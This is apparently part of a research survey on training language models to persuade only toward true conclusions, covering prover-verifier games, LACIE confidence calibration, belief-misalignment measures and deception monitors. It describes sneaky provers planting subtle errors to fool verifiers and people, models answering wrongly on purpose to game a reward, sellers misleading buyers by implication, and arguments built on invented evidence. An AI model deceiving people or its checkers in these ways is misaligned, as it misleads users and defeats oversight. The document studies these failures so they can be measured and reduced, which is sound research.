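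People's beliefs can drift back even before a conversation ends, as they did with GPT-5, so a reward based on the peak belief change would overstate the effect. Waiting days or weeks to measure beliefs again is too slow to do between updates to the persuader, but it could be part of the periodic human checks. The trainer could ask the same participants for their beliefs a month later and compare versions of the persuader by how much of the change remained.

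## Training a persuader and its checker together

When a persuader learns to exploit its simulated audience, the trainer can collect the messages that fooled the audience, teach the audience to reject them, and repeat the process. Researchers call this a prover-verifier game. The prover is the persuader, and the verifier is an audience that learns to judge whether what it reads is correct. These games are the closest tested method to training a model to persuade only toward facts. In the best-known version, half of the prover's training rewards it for being convincing when an independent label marks its message as correct, and the other half rewards it for being convincing when it is wrong, so that the verifier can practice detecting errors.

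### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game as a way for a weak but trusted model, the verifier, to get reliable help from a powerful but untrusted one, the prover. Training on yes-or-no questions reduces a quantity called the loss. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the right answer, and the prover's is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not "yes" is right. The prover therefore gets ungated persuasion training, and the truth label affects it only through the verifier. When the right answer is "yes", both models do better if the prover makes a good case, but when it is "no", the prover does better by deceiving the verifier and the verifier does better by detecting the deception.

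A good verifier is both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the right answer is "no". Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier that accepted everything would still be complete, and one that rejected everything would still be sound.

Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on who commits first. If the prover first commits to a way of arguing, the verifier can use any difference between the prover's messages in true and false cases to reject the false ones, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule that only a valid proof satisfies, and the prover's best response is to supply valid proofs wherever they exist. If they commit at the same time, they can get stuck with a verifier that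 ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues compared eight orderings and proved that only two guarantee a complete and sound verifier. In both, the verifier commits before the prover and before anyone sees the question.

In one of their experiments, the verifier had to decide whether a small picture contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the picture, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the plus or, if there wasn't one, of whatever looked most like it. The verifier looked there and rejected the fakes. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, and the verifier still accepted every true case and no false ones. A second verifier, trained with a prover whose goal was always the right answer, had not learned to resist a dishonest prover and accepted every false case in the same test.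 (The tables label these results as precision, but the captions call them specificity, the share of false cases rejected, and only specificity fits the numbers.)

### Rounds of helpful and sneaky solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to grade-school math word problems. The prover writes a worked solution, and a program checks its final answer against the known one. The verifier scores the solution. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiments the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

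Each round starts by training the verifier to score right solutions higher than wrong solutions to the same problem. In the first round, these solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, always with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning. A prompt randomly assigns the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. The goal in both roles is a solution that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful role's solution should be correct and the sneaky role's should be wrong, with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. In the main runs, each round ends once the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful role's correct ones, by which point the prover has overoptimised against that round's verifier.

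The new solutions then join the verifier's training data, and both models go back to their starting weights. Only the data carries over between rounds. The next verifier is trained on the old exploit, so the sneaky role has to find another.

The flaws became subtler over the rounds. Early sneaky solutions contained garbled sentences and several mistakes each. In a solution from round 3, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. The solution's only mistake is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

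### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues define completeness more strictly than Anil and colleagues do. The helpful prover must solve every problem correctly, and the verifier must accept all of its solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same model family could write. The experiments test weaker versions of both conditions, in which the prover is usually right and the verifier resists a limited set of attacks.

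Their theorem states that both properties hold exactly when the game is at a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. At such an equilibrium, the verifier has chosen its best rule, given that the prover will respond to any rule in whatever way earns the most reward. The theorem assumes that the prover is deterministic and can produce any solution to any problem, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. It also assumes that a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more reward than one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, the more convincing one earns more.

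The proof also assumes that the verifier can be perfect, which is the hardest assumption to accept. A small model may be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one on some problems, however good the explanation. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't match their assumptions exactly and that training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

Anil and colleagues proved the earlier theorem for a prover limited to a single message with no randomness. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the result fails without such restrictions. An equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid verifier, even on some problems where a valid one exists. Hammond and Adam-Day's replacement judges the verifier by its worst-case error instead of its average error, and lets it ask questions.

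Letting the verifier question the prover can make a large difference. In one test, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of points had the same structure. Some verifiers could pick a random point in one network and ask the prover to find the matching point in the other. These verifiers became almost perfect, while those that received a single message did not improve. On a harder task, finding small bugs in computer programs, GPT-4o provers helped GPT-4o-mini verifiers much less. The best versions of the game raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

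### The three rewards

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover. In the table, V is the verifier's score for a solution and V̄ is the average score of the batch, the set of solutions written for the same problem in the same role. A solution fits the role if it is right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky one.

| Reward | Fits the role | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-gated convincingness | V | −2 |
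| Signed relative convincingness, if V is above V̄ | V − V̄ | −(V − V̄) |
| Signed relative convincingness, otherwise | −1 | −1 |
| Convincingness alone (no roles) | V | V |

The first is a gated reward with a fixed penalty of −2, chosen because the verifier's scores are almost always higher. The second resembles the signed reward, except that any solution with a below-average score gets −1, whether right or wrong. The third is ungated persuasion training.

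Here is an invented batch of four solutions with an average score of 1.0. The table shows what each would earn in either role.

| Solution | V | Gated, helpful | Signed, helpful | Gated, sneaky | Signed, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 1.8 | +1.8 | +0.8 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Right but muddled | 0.6 | +0.6 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong, subtle flaw | 1.4 | −2 | −0.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong, obvious flaw | 0.2 | −2 | −1 | +0.2 | −1 |

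In the sneaky role, the gated reward gives an obvious mistake +0.2 and a clear, correct solution −2. A prover that usually gets the answer right can therefore gain a lot just by being wrong, even if the mistake is obvious. The signed reward gives an obvious mistake −1, slightly less than it gives a clear, correct solution, so the prover has to stay convincing while it learns to be wrong. This fits the training runs, where the sneaky role's accuracy fell quickly under the gated reward but its solutions became convincing only slowly.

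Kirchner and colleagues hypothesise that this hurts the verifier. If the two roles drift into different styles early on, nearly everything in one style is right and nearly everything in the other is wrong, so the verifier can score well by recognising the style and learns little about checking mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With the signed reward, the model identified the role almost perfectly by the end of the first round but was close to chance in the last. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout, and the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool.

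The comparison wasn't quite fair to the gated reward, because the researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the signed one. They also never showed people the solutions from gated training. But it is striking that the gated reward meets both of the theorem's conditions, while the signed reward breaks the first. In the helpful role, the signed reward gives the subtle mistake −0.4 and the muddled but correct solution −1. Someone training a persuader to move people only toward facts would not want the mistake to score higher.

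The result also has a limited scope, because the problem came from using the gated reward in two opposed roles and then training a verifier on the output. A persuader that argued only for what it judged to be true would not produce two contrasting styles, but it would also give a verifier few convincing falsehoods to learn from.

### Stronger verifiers and readable solutions

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover without a verifier for comparison. They rewarded it only for correct final answers, so nothing in training favoured solutions that a reader could follow. The prover became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging them as when judging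 less optimised solutions.

The verifiers in the game became harder to fool. The researchers measured this by training new provers only in the sneaky role and counting the training steps each needed to find an exploit. That number generally rose from round to round. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

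The game worked similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. One solution to a question about a man's age rambled about "useful naming conventions" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover can easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They also acknowledge that they may have chosen poor settings for these sizes.

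In the main human test, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct, with at most 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful role's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did about as well as they had on solutions from the prover before the game, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the trained prover solved many more of the problems. The game kept solutions about as readable as they had been at the start, whereas training on correctness had made them less readable. But the wrong solutions in this test were the helpful role's own mistakes, so the test did not measure whether people could resist deliberate deception.

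The evidence on deception comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had one minute per solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, which the paper's abstract reports as a finding. According to an appendix, the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the fall, but practice should have raised their accuracy. A prover that learns to fool a small model plausibly also gets better at fooling people, and this pilot is weak evidence for that.

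When the prover was rewarded only for being convincing, each round of training continued until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Its solutions were then added to the next verifier's training data. This overoptimisation generally took longer to set in as the rounds went on, so truth labels given only to the verifier can still restrain the prover, as in the game of Anil and colleagues. People did not judge solutions from later rounds any more accurately, but this result comes from the same pilot.

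### The cost in accuracy

OpenAI reports that the prover trained in the game gained half as much accuracy as the one trained only on correctness. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that it may partly come from their design, because the prover works out its answer in the same text that the verifier reads. Making that text easier to read may leave less room for reasoning.

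Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate solving a problem from making the solution checkable. They first train a solver only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, must then rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the true answer, writes convincing solutions that reach a different one.

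| Model | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator loses almost no accuracy, but this follows almost automatically from its instructions to keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. The last row makes the advantage over the original game look larger than it is. Kim and Lee's version of that game achieved only about a quarter of the solver's gain, compared with half in OpenAI's. They used much smaller models and a different training method, and they stopped training after four rounds because the sneaky role could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Their prover also had no chance to think before writing its solution, which they note may have lowered its accuracy.

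Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples is discouraging. The problem is to find how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator works out the same two numbers but gives the answer as 126. The explanations are shorter than before training, but neither shows the addition, which is the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

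The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator has to explain the solver's answer whether or not it is right. The training reward subtracted points for a convincing explanation of a wrong answer, but it subtracted 2 points for any explanation with a below-average score. Because the researchers compared only four explanations at a time, a convincing explanation could only lose less than 2 points, so the translator still did better by keeping its explanations of wrong answers convincing. A trainer could divide persuasion the same way, with one model deciding what is true and another explaining it, but would have to let the second model decline to argue.

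Other research suggests that the tension isn't limited to school mathematics. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. They used 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The more accurate models tended to help the weak ones less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked second to last in helpfulness, but the third most accurate ranked first, so high accuracy doesn't rule out usable reasoning. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a way to keep reasoning usable without a verifier's score. The method keeps the correctness reward but changes how the model produces its attempts, so that a weaker partner can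 still follow and continue them.

### Other ways to train the pair

The trainer also has to decide how to reward the checker, and some choices backfire. *$V_1$* (2026) describes training a single model both to write solutions and to compare them in pairs. If both solutions in a pair can be wrong, the model may start to write empty ones, because these are easy to identify as wrong and earn a high reward for checking. A persuader that shared its checker's reward could similarly learn to make its bad arguments easy to spot, which would inflate the checker's score.

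Labels for final answers also don't show where an argument goes wrong. *SPC* (2025) addresses this by training a sneaky model to plant one bad step in a solution and a critic to find it. To confirm that the step is bad, the researchers have another model finish the problem many times from both the original step and the altered one. They keep the example only if that model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes a looser approach, RL-Tango, in which the verifier learns to judge individual steps even though its reward depends only on outcomes.

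Retraining a checker can also protect qualities of writing that have not been labeled. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a correctness reward with a discriminator, a second model that keeps learning throughout training to tell the first model's text from human examples. This could discourage the unreadable style that correctness training produced at OpenAI. It would do less against a persuader that flatters readers or sounds overconfident, because people write that way too.

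### From worked solutions to claims about the world

A solution to a school problem contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it. The same is true of a good explanation of the canoe puzzle, since the reader can follow the displacement argument. Most factual claims, however, rest on evidence outside the message. A persuader arguing that a law raised lawmakers' office budgets might cite the bill, but a persuader arguing for a false version could cite an invented bill in the same words. A verifier that receives only the text must accept both messages or reject both, so it can't be both complete and sound, however long it trains. The verifier in the plus-sign experiment succeeded because it had the picture. A checker for factual claims would similarly need sources that the persuader doesn't control.

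The verifier judges solutions without any prior opinion about the answer, such as how much paint the flatmates need, and its score only ranks solutions to the same problem. The game therefore has no change in belief to reward, and a scoring-rule reward would need a verifier that reports probabilities. The contractors had no prior opinions to give up either. A contractor who correctly marked a solution as wrong counted as a success, whereas persuasion training would count an argument that did not change its reader's mind as a failure. These experiments did not test whether clearer solutions would help the 81% of students who got the canoe puzzle wrong.

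The OpenAI experiments used only problems with known answers, all from one set of fairly easy questions. Kirchner and colleagues left unlabeled problems to future research, hoping that the habit of writing legibly would carry over to them.

Several of the methods would still help someone train a persuader toward facts. When messages fool the audience, they could add those messages to its next round of training. They could test each new audience against new persuaders as well as the one it trained with. They could also check whether a small model can tell honest arguments from dishonest ones by style alone. If it can, the audience might be doing the same.

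The sneaky role is harder to adopt safely. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one and that the skill could carry over to manipulating people. In the OpenAI experiments, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts, so anyone who could change the prompt could have made the helpful prover act as the sneaky one. A trainer could give the sneaky role to a separate model and never release it. Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky-only provers, but they used them to attack finished verifiers and did not test whether a helpful prover trained as a separate model would explain things just as well.

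## Rewarding speakers for what listeners come to believe

A sneaky prover earns a reward when its reader accepts a wrong answer. Two other methods reward a speaker when the listener reaches a correct belief, which can mean correctly doubting the speaker. One teaches models not to sound overconfident in their trivia answers. The other trains a simulated house seller to stop misleading buyers.

### One question in LACIE

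Language models tend to sound certain whether or not they are right. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) tried to correct this by training a speaker on a listener's reactions. It addresses both explicit confidence, such as "I'm 25% sure", and implicit confidence, conveyed through tone, detail and personal anecdotes.

The training data come from 10,000 questions in TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers. For a question such as who was Australia's first prime minister, the speaker, an open model called Mistral-7B, writes ten answers of a sentence or two each. A program checks the name in each answer against the correct one, Edmund Barton. A second copy of Mistral-7B plays the listener, with a prompt to pretend that it knows nothing about the world and to accept an answer only if it sounds confident. This instruction is hard for models to follow,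 so the software also blanks out the name. The listener gives a probability of accepting the answer, and anything above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.

Four of the ten answers might look like this (the probabilities and some of the wording are invented).

| Answer | Right or wrong | Listener's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm very sure it was Edmund Barton. | Right | 0.95 | Accepted |
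| It was Alfred Deakin. I know because I read his biography. | Wrong | 0.90 | Accepted |
| Edmund Barton. Confidence: 25%. | Right | 0.30 | Rejected |
| Alfred Deakin, but I'm only guessing. | Wrong | 0.20 | Rejected |

In LACIE's order of preference, a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that the listener rejects tie for best. A right answer rejected comes next, and a wrong answer accepted is worst. The four answers therefore give five training pairs:

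- confident Barton over confident Deakin
- confident Barton over hesitant Barton
- hesitant Deakin over confident Deakin
- hesitant Barton over confident Deakin
- hesitant Deakin over hesitant Barton

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues collected 2,757 pairs of each type and then used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the speaker's weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. All the answers are written before training starts, so the speaker has less opportunity to find phrases that fool the listener than under GRPO, although methods of this kind can also overoptimise.

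The last pair is strange because it teaches the speaker to prefer the wrong name when it sounds unsure of both. The models that Tan and colleagues trained exploited a similar gap by answering wrongly on purpose. Here the other pairs provide some protection, since two of the five types favour the right name and only this one favours the wrong one. Mistral's accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed, going from 59% to 60%.

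### What a rejected wrong answer teaches

Rewarding rejection matters most on questions that the speaker always gets wrong. If all ten answers name the wrong prime minister, the speaker learns nothing from a gated reward or from training on correctness. LACIE can still form pairs if the listener accepts some of the answers and rejects others, and the speaker learns from every such pair to sound less sure. It also learns to sound more sure on questions that it always gets right. The speaker can thus learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong without learning the answers.

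The signed reward also credits a speaker for making a listener doubt something false, but it treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. LACIE treats the first mistake as worse. In their test on people, the researchers also penalized it more: they gave 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −1 for accepting a wrong one and −0.5 for rejecting a right one. If a speaker has a probability p of being right, the expected score is 2p − 1 when the listener accepts the answer and 1 − 1.5p when the listener rejects it. The speaker should therefore try to sound convincing only when p is above about 57%.

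LACIE's training pairs rank responses but don't give them point values. Anyone adapting LACIE to reinforcement learning would have to choose those values, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) suggests that the choice can determine how training ends. In experiments with logic problems, code and school mathematics, no run ended in bluffing if honesty had a higher expected reward than bluffing for the model before training. A run that began slightly below that threshold could still avoid bluffing if the model got better at the task fast enough. On one logic task, starting with a high reward for honesty and then lowering it kept the model at least 67% honest, whereas honesty fell to between 4% and 15% when the same model was trained with the lower reward from the start.

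### What the listener adds

To test whether the listener was necessary, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained another speaker on correctness alone, using pairs in which the right answer was preferred to the wrong one. The table uses results from the final version of *LACIE* to show how the simulated listener responded to each version of Mistral-7B on 1,000 new trivia questions.

| Speaker | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Gave no answer |
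|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 370 | 250 | 115 | 0.8% |
| Trained on correctness alone | 258 | 139 | 286 | 8.9% |
| LACIE | 252 | 109 | 173 | 25.3% |

Training on correctness alone achieved most of the drop in wrong answers accepted, 111 of the 141. But this was partly because it made the speaker less convincing in general, since the listener also rejected more than half of its right answers. LACIE made the speaker less convincing mainly when it was wrong. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer, the listener assigns the right one a higher probability 74% of the time with LACIE, 58% with correctness alone and 54% with no training (chance is 50%). Across three models, LACIE beat correctness alone on this measure by an average of 13.3 points.

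LACIE's lead varied by model. For the chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, it was a single point. For the chat version with 70 billion, LACIE scored 70%, while a prompt asking the model without LACIE training to state its confidence as a percentage scored 69%. But the prompt was better at separating answers to accept from answers to reject. With it, 83% of accepted answers were right, compared with 79% for LACIE, and 97% of right answers were accepted, compared with 87%. A large model that can already put a number on its confidence may gain little from LACIE.

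The researchers also tested Mistral with human listeners. Five annotators accepted or rejected each speaker's answers to 100 trivia questions. Excluding questions whose answers the annotators already knew left 79 answers from the untrained speaker and 78 from LACIE. The annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the untrained speaker and 17 from LACIE, a drop of 47%. They accepted 31 of the untrained speaker's 37 right answers and 30 of LACIE's 37.

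This is better than the result with the simulated listener, because people were no more likely to reject LACIE's right answers. But the test was very small. The annotators also never saw the speaker trained on correctness alone, so it is unclear how much of the 47% drop required training with a listener. With the simulated listener, training on correctness alone cut wrong acceptances by 44%, though it also reduced acceptance of right answers much more than LACIE did.

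LACIE also helped on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, although the speaker had trained only on trivia. A judge model rated 27% of the untrained speaker's answers truthful, 39% after training on correctness alone and 55% after LACIE. The listener thus accounts for 16 of the 28 points gained. The share of answers that the judge found informative fell from 99% to 90%. Answering "I don't know" counts as truthful but uninformative, so these answers could explain up to about a third of the gain.

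### The cost of "I don't know"

Every answer in the training data named somebody or something, so no example taught the speaker to decline a question. The Mistral model trained with LACIE still declined a quarter of the trivia questions, and its choices of which to decline were mostly sensible. The untrained model had answered 33% of the declined questions correctly, compared with 62% of the rest. When the researchers asked the untrained model each question 40 times, its answers also varied more on the declined questions than on the others.

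But a third of the declined questions is a lot of right answers to lose, and the largest model lost a larger share. Untrained Llama 3 70B would have been right on 47% of the questions that its LACIE version declined. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues for giving such answers while expressing honest doubt, so that a mistake becomes a hypothesis the reader can check. This fits LACIE's aim better than declining does, because its preference order already ranks a hesitant wrong answer as tied for best.

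The confident answers also explain little. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained speaker answered "December" with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers also note that speakers invent memories, such as having learned about an event at school, both before and after training. The listener judges only how an answer sounds, so a speaker could do as well on the canoe puzzle by saying "It falls, obviously" as by explaining displacement.

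Confidence is a reliable signal only if the speaker doesn't misuse it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that models can become more confident in defending an answer while still rating it unlikely to be true. LACIE trains a speaker that is trying to answer the question, and the researchers did not check whether the speaker's confidence still matches its accuracy when it is told to mislead.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) comes closer to the scoring-rule reward. A model writes a passage, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question. The model is rewarded for how accurate those probabilities are, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Unlike a listener who must accept or reject, this reader can express 70% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses no listener and applies a scoring rule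 to the confidence a model states in its own answer. This is simpler, but it gives the trainer no control over how tone and detail affect what people believe.

### Measuring how far a conversation misleads

LACIE deals with one short answer at a time, whereas Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) score whole conversations in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. In their main task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Five facts about the house are fixed in advance: whether it is big, has a garage, has a basement, has a backyard, and is in a quiet neighbourhood. After each of the seller's messages, another language model estimates what the buyer believes about each fact.

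The distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth is the sum of |truth − belief| over the five facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the buyer is wrong about two of them, the distance is 2. Belief misalignment measures how much this distance grew per message:

misalignment = (distance at the end − distance at the start) / number of the seller's messages

A positive score means the buyer ended up further from the truth. For a single fact, the bracketed term is the negative of the signed reward, so a seller that minimises misalignment moves the buyer toward the facts.

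An earlier measure, deceptive regret, adds up how much the buyer's beliefs changed after each message, whatever the direction. Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a seller who tells the truth throughout. The buyer starts out believing the house has all five features, but it has no garage or basement.

| | Beliefs that are wrong | Beliefs that just changed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | |
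| After the first update | 2 | 2 |
| After the second update | 1 | 3 |
| After the third update | 0 | 1 |

Misalignment is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67, which correctly indicates that the seller is honest. Regret is (2 + 3 + 1)/3, or 2, which is near the top of its usual range for this task and wrongly suggests that the seller is highly deceptive. Penalising regret would therefore train the seller not to correct anybody.

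The example also shows how noisy the readings are. According to them, the buyer stopped believing the house had a backyard before the seller had mentioned it, and later stopped believing the neighbourhood was quiet, although the seller had said it was. Misalignment depends only on the first and last readings, so such errors in the middle of a conversation do not affect it, but any error in those two does.

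Dividing by the number of messages means that a model in training could reduce its penalty by sending more messages. A seller who misleads the buyer about two facts scores 0.5 over four messages, but only 0.25 over eight.

### Hints and omissions

Misalignment is based on the listener's beliefs instead of the speaker's sentences, so it can detect a speaker who misleads without lying. In one sample conversation, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel" until the customer assumes it has one. A judge model looking for deceptive statements found none, but misalignment was 0.6.

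Omissions are harder to penalise because a measure of change in belief can't penalise a speaker for leaving a false belief alone. The gated, signed and scoring-rule rewards all share this limitation. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a charity worker who never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children, which leaves the donor believing that it has. They take the conversation's score of 0.25 as evidence that the measure catches omissions, but the donor already believed this at the start, so it adds nothing to the score. The 0.25 comes from two other changes. The donor came to believe, wrongly, that the charity was new and had high administrative costs, and stopped believing that a kitchen was planned in Kenya, though the worker had described it in great detail.

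Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Misalignment had the highest correlation with their ratings, at 0.788, followed by regret at 0.738 and a judge model's count of deceptive messages at 0.672. If the correlations were calculated across the 60 conversations, each has a margin of error of around 0.1, so the difference between misalignment and regret may be due to chance.

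The paper's figure that models deceive in about 26% of their turns, even when the prompt's goal seems harmless, apparently comes from the same judge model's count. It is an average over four tasks, with rates of 12% for nutrition advice, 17% for charity appeals, 36% for house showings and 40% for bargaining over a set of objects.

More worryingly, five of the eight models had higher misalignment in the house task when prompted to be honest than when prompted to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect, for instance by adding so many caveats that they confuse the buyer. It is also possible that the measure is unreliable in this task, which is the one they used for training.

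### Training the seller

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate existing conversations, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward at the end of each conversation, which can combine the seller's success with a penalty for misalignment. The version rewarded only for low misalignment misled buyers the least. Values in both columns range from 0 to 1.

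| Model | Task success | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-following version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of existing conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Preference training for success and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the 77.6% reduction that Abdulhai and colleagues report. Task success also fell by about a quarter, though they describe the loss as insignificant. Some loss is expected, since an honest seller should fail to interest buyers whom the house doesn't suit. But imitating filtered conversations halved misalignment with almost no loss of success, so a trainer should probably try that first.

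The percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on what a score of zero means. Before rescaling, misalignment in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers simply stretched that range to run from 0 to 1, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score 0.67. The standard model scored 0.49, so it would have left buyers better informed on average than they were before the conversation. Training would then have made a fairly informative seller much more informative, which is a good result but not the same as removing three-quarters of its deception.

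### Listeners who don't argue back

On that reading, the trained seller is close to a persuader under the signed reward. The main difference is that the buyer isn't told to be suspicious, and the researchers' formal model assumes a listener who believes almost any statement. The seller can correct a false belief about the garage by mentioning that there isn't one. LACIE's listener acts as if it has no beliefs, and its human test excluded anyone who knew the answer.

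| | LACIE | Belief misalignment | Full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's belief beforehand | None | May be wrong, but easy to change | May be wrong and firmly held |
| What the speaker has to do | Sound as sure as it should | State the facts | Give reasons that change the listener's mind |
| Test of the trained speaker on people | Five annotators | None | Not yet built |

Neither experiment includes a listener who resists correction, such as one who insists that the water in the pool must rise. The speakers learned when to make listeners believe them and what to disclose, but they were not rewarded for finding a better explanation after the first one failed. The results therefore can't show whether rewarding accurate belief makes a model better at persuading people of true claims.

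A trainer could build in resistance to persuasion by changing how either the listener or the speaker is trained. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), a follow-up by the LACIE researchers, trains the listener. Persuasion-balanced training of this kind could produce a buyer that gives way only to good reasons. For the speaker, the reward that Liu and colleagues use for each turn can include questions with a negative sign, such as whether the listener feels pressured, so that a drop in pressure earns reward, though their experiments used only positive questions. Combining a negative question with truth labels would discourage a persuader from wearing down a stubborn listener. To check the result on people, a trainer could compute misalignment from their own reports. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* collected such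 reports turn by turn in 255 conversations.

Another limitation is that someone has to list the relevant facts and beliefs in advance, which is easy for five features of a house but impractical for an open-ended task. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of Abdulhai and colleagues and replaces the list with a monitor, a second model that reads the full record of what an agent did and tries to expose deception. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's report. The monitor earns c points for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none and −c for any other report. The agent loses points whenever the verifier confirms an accusation.

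Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour can persist even when the verifier makes mistakes. Without verifier error, a correct report scores at least c points more than an incorrect one. If the verifier's average score for any report is off by at most ε, this gap shrinks by at most 2ε, so the monitor still does best by reporting correctly as long as ε is below c/2. The penalty must also exceed what the agent gains by deceiving. In experiments with small models, the method did 26.0% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. It also raised success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task, and the gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

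This removes the need for a list of facts, but the reward no longer depends on what the listener believes. The laptop agent would lose points only if the monitor flagged the remark about a responsive panel as misleading and the verifier confirmed it, whatever the customer believed.

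## True conclusions supported by false arguments

A persuader can persuade its audience of a fact by inventing evidence for it. None of the rewards in the training scheme discourages this, because the truth label applies only to the conclusion, not to the statements supporting it.

Suppose two attempts at the canoe puzzle both argue, correctly, that the water level falls, to an audience that starts at 20%. The first explains displacement and leaves the audience at 60%. The second says that physicists tried it with 40 canoes in 2019 and the water fell every time. No such experiment took place, but the audience ends at 80%. (The percentages are invented too.)

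| Argument | Gated | Signed | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.48 | +1.10 |
| Invented experiment | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +1.39 |

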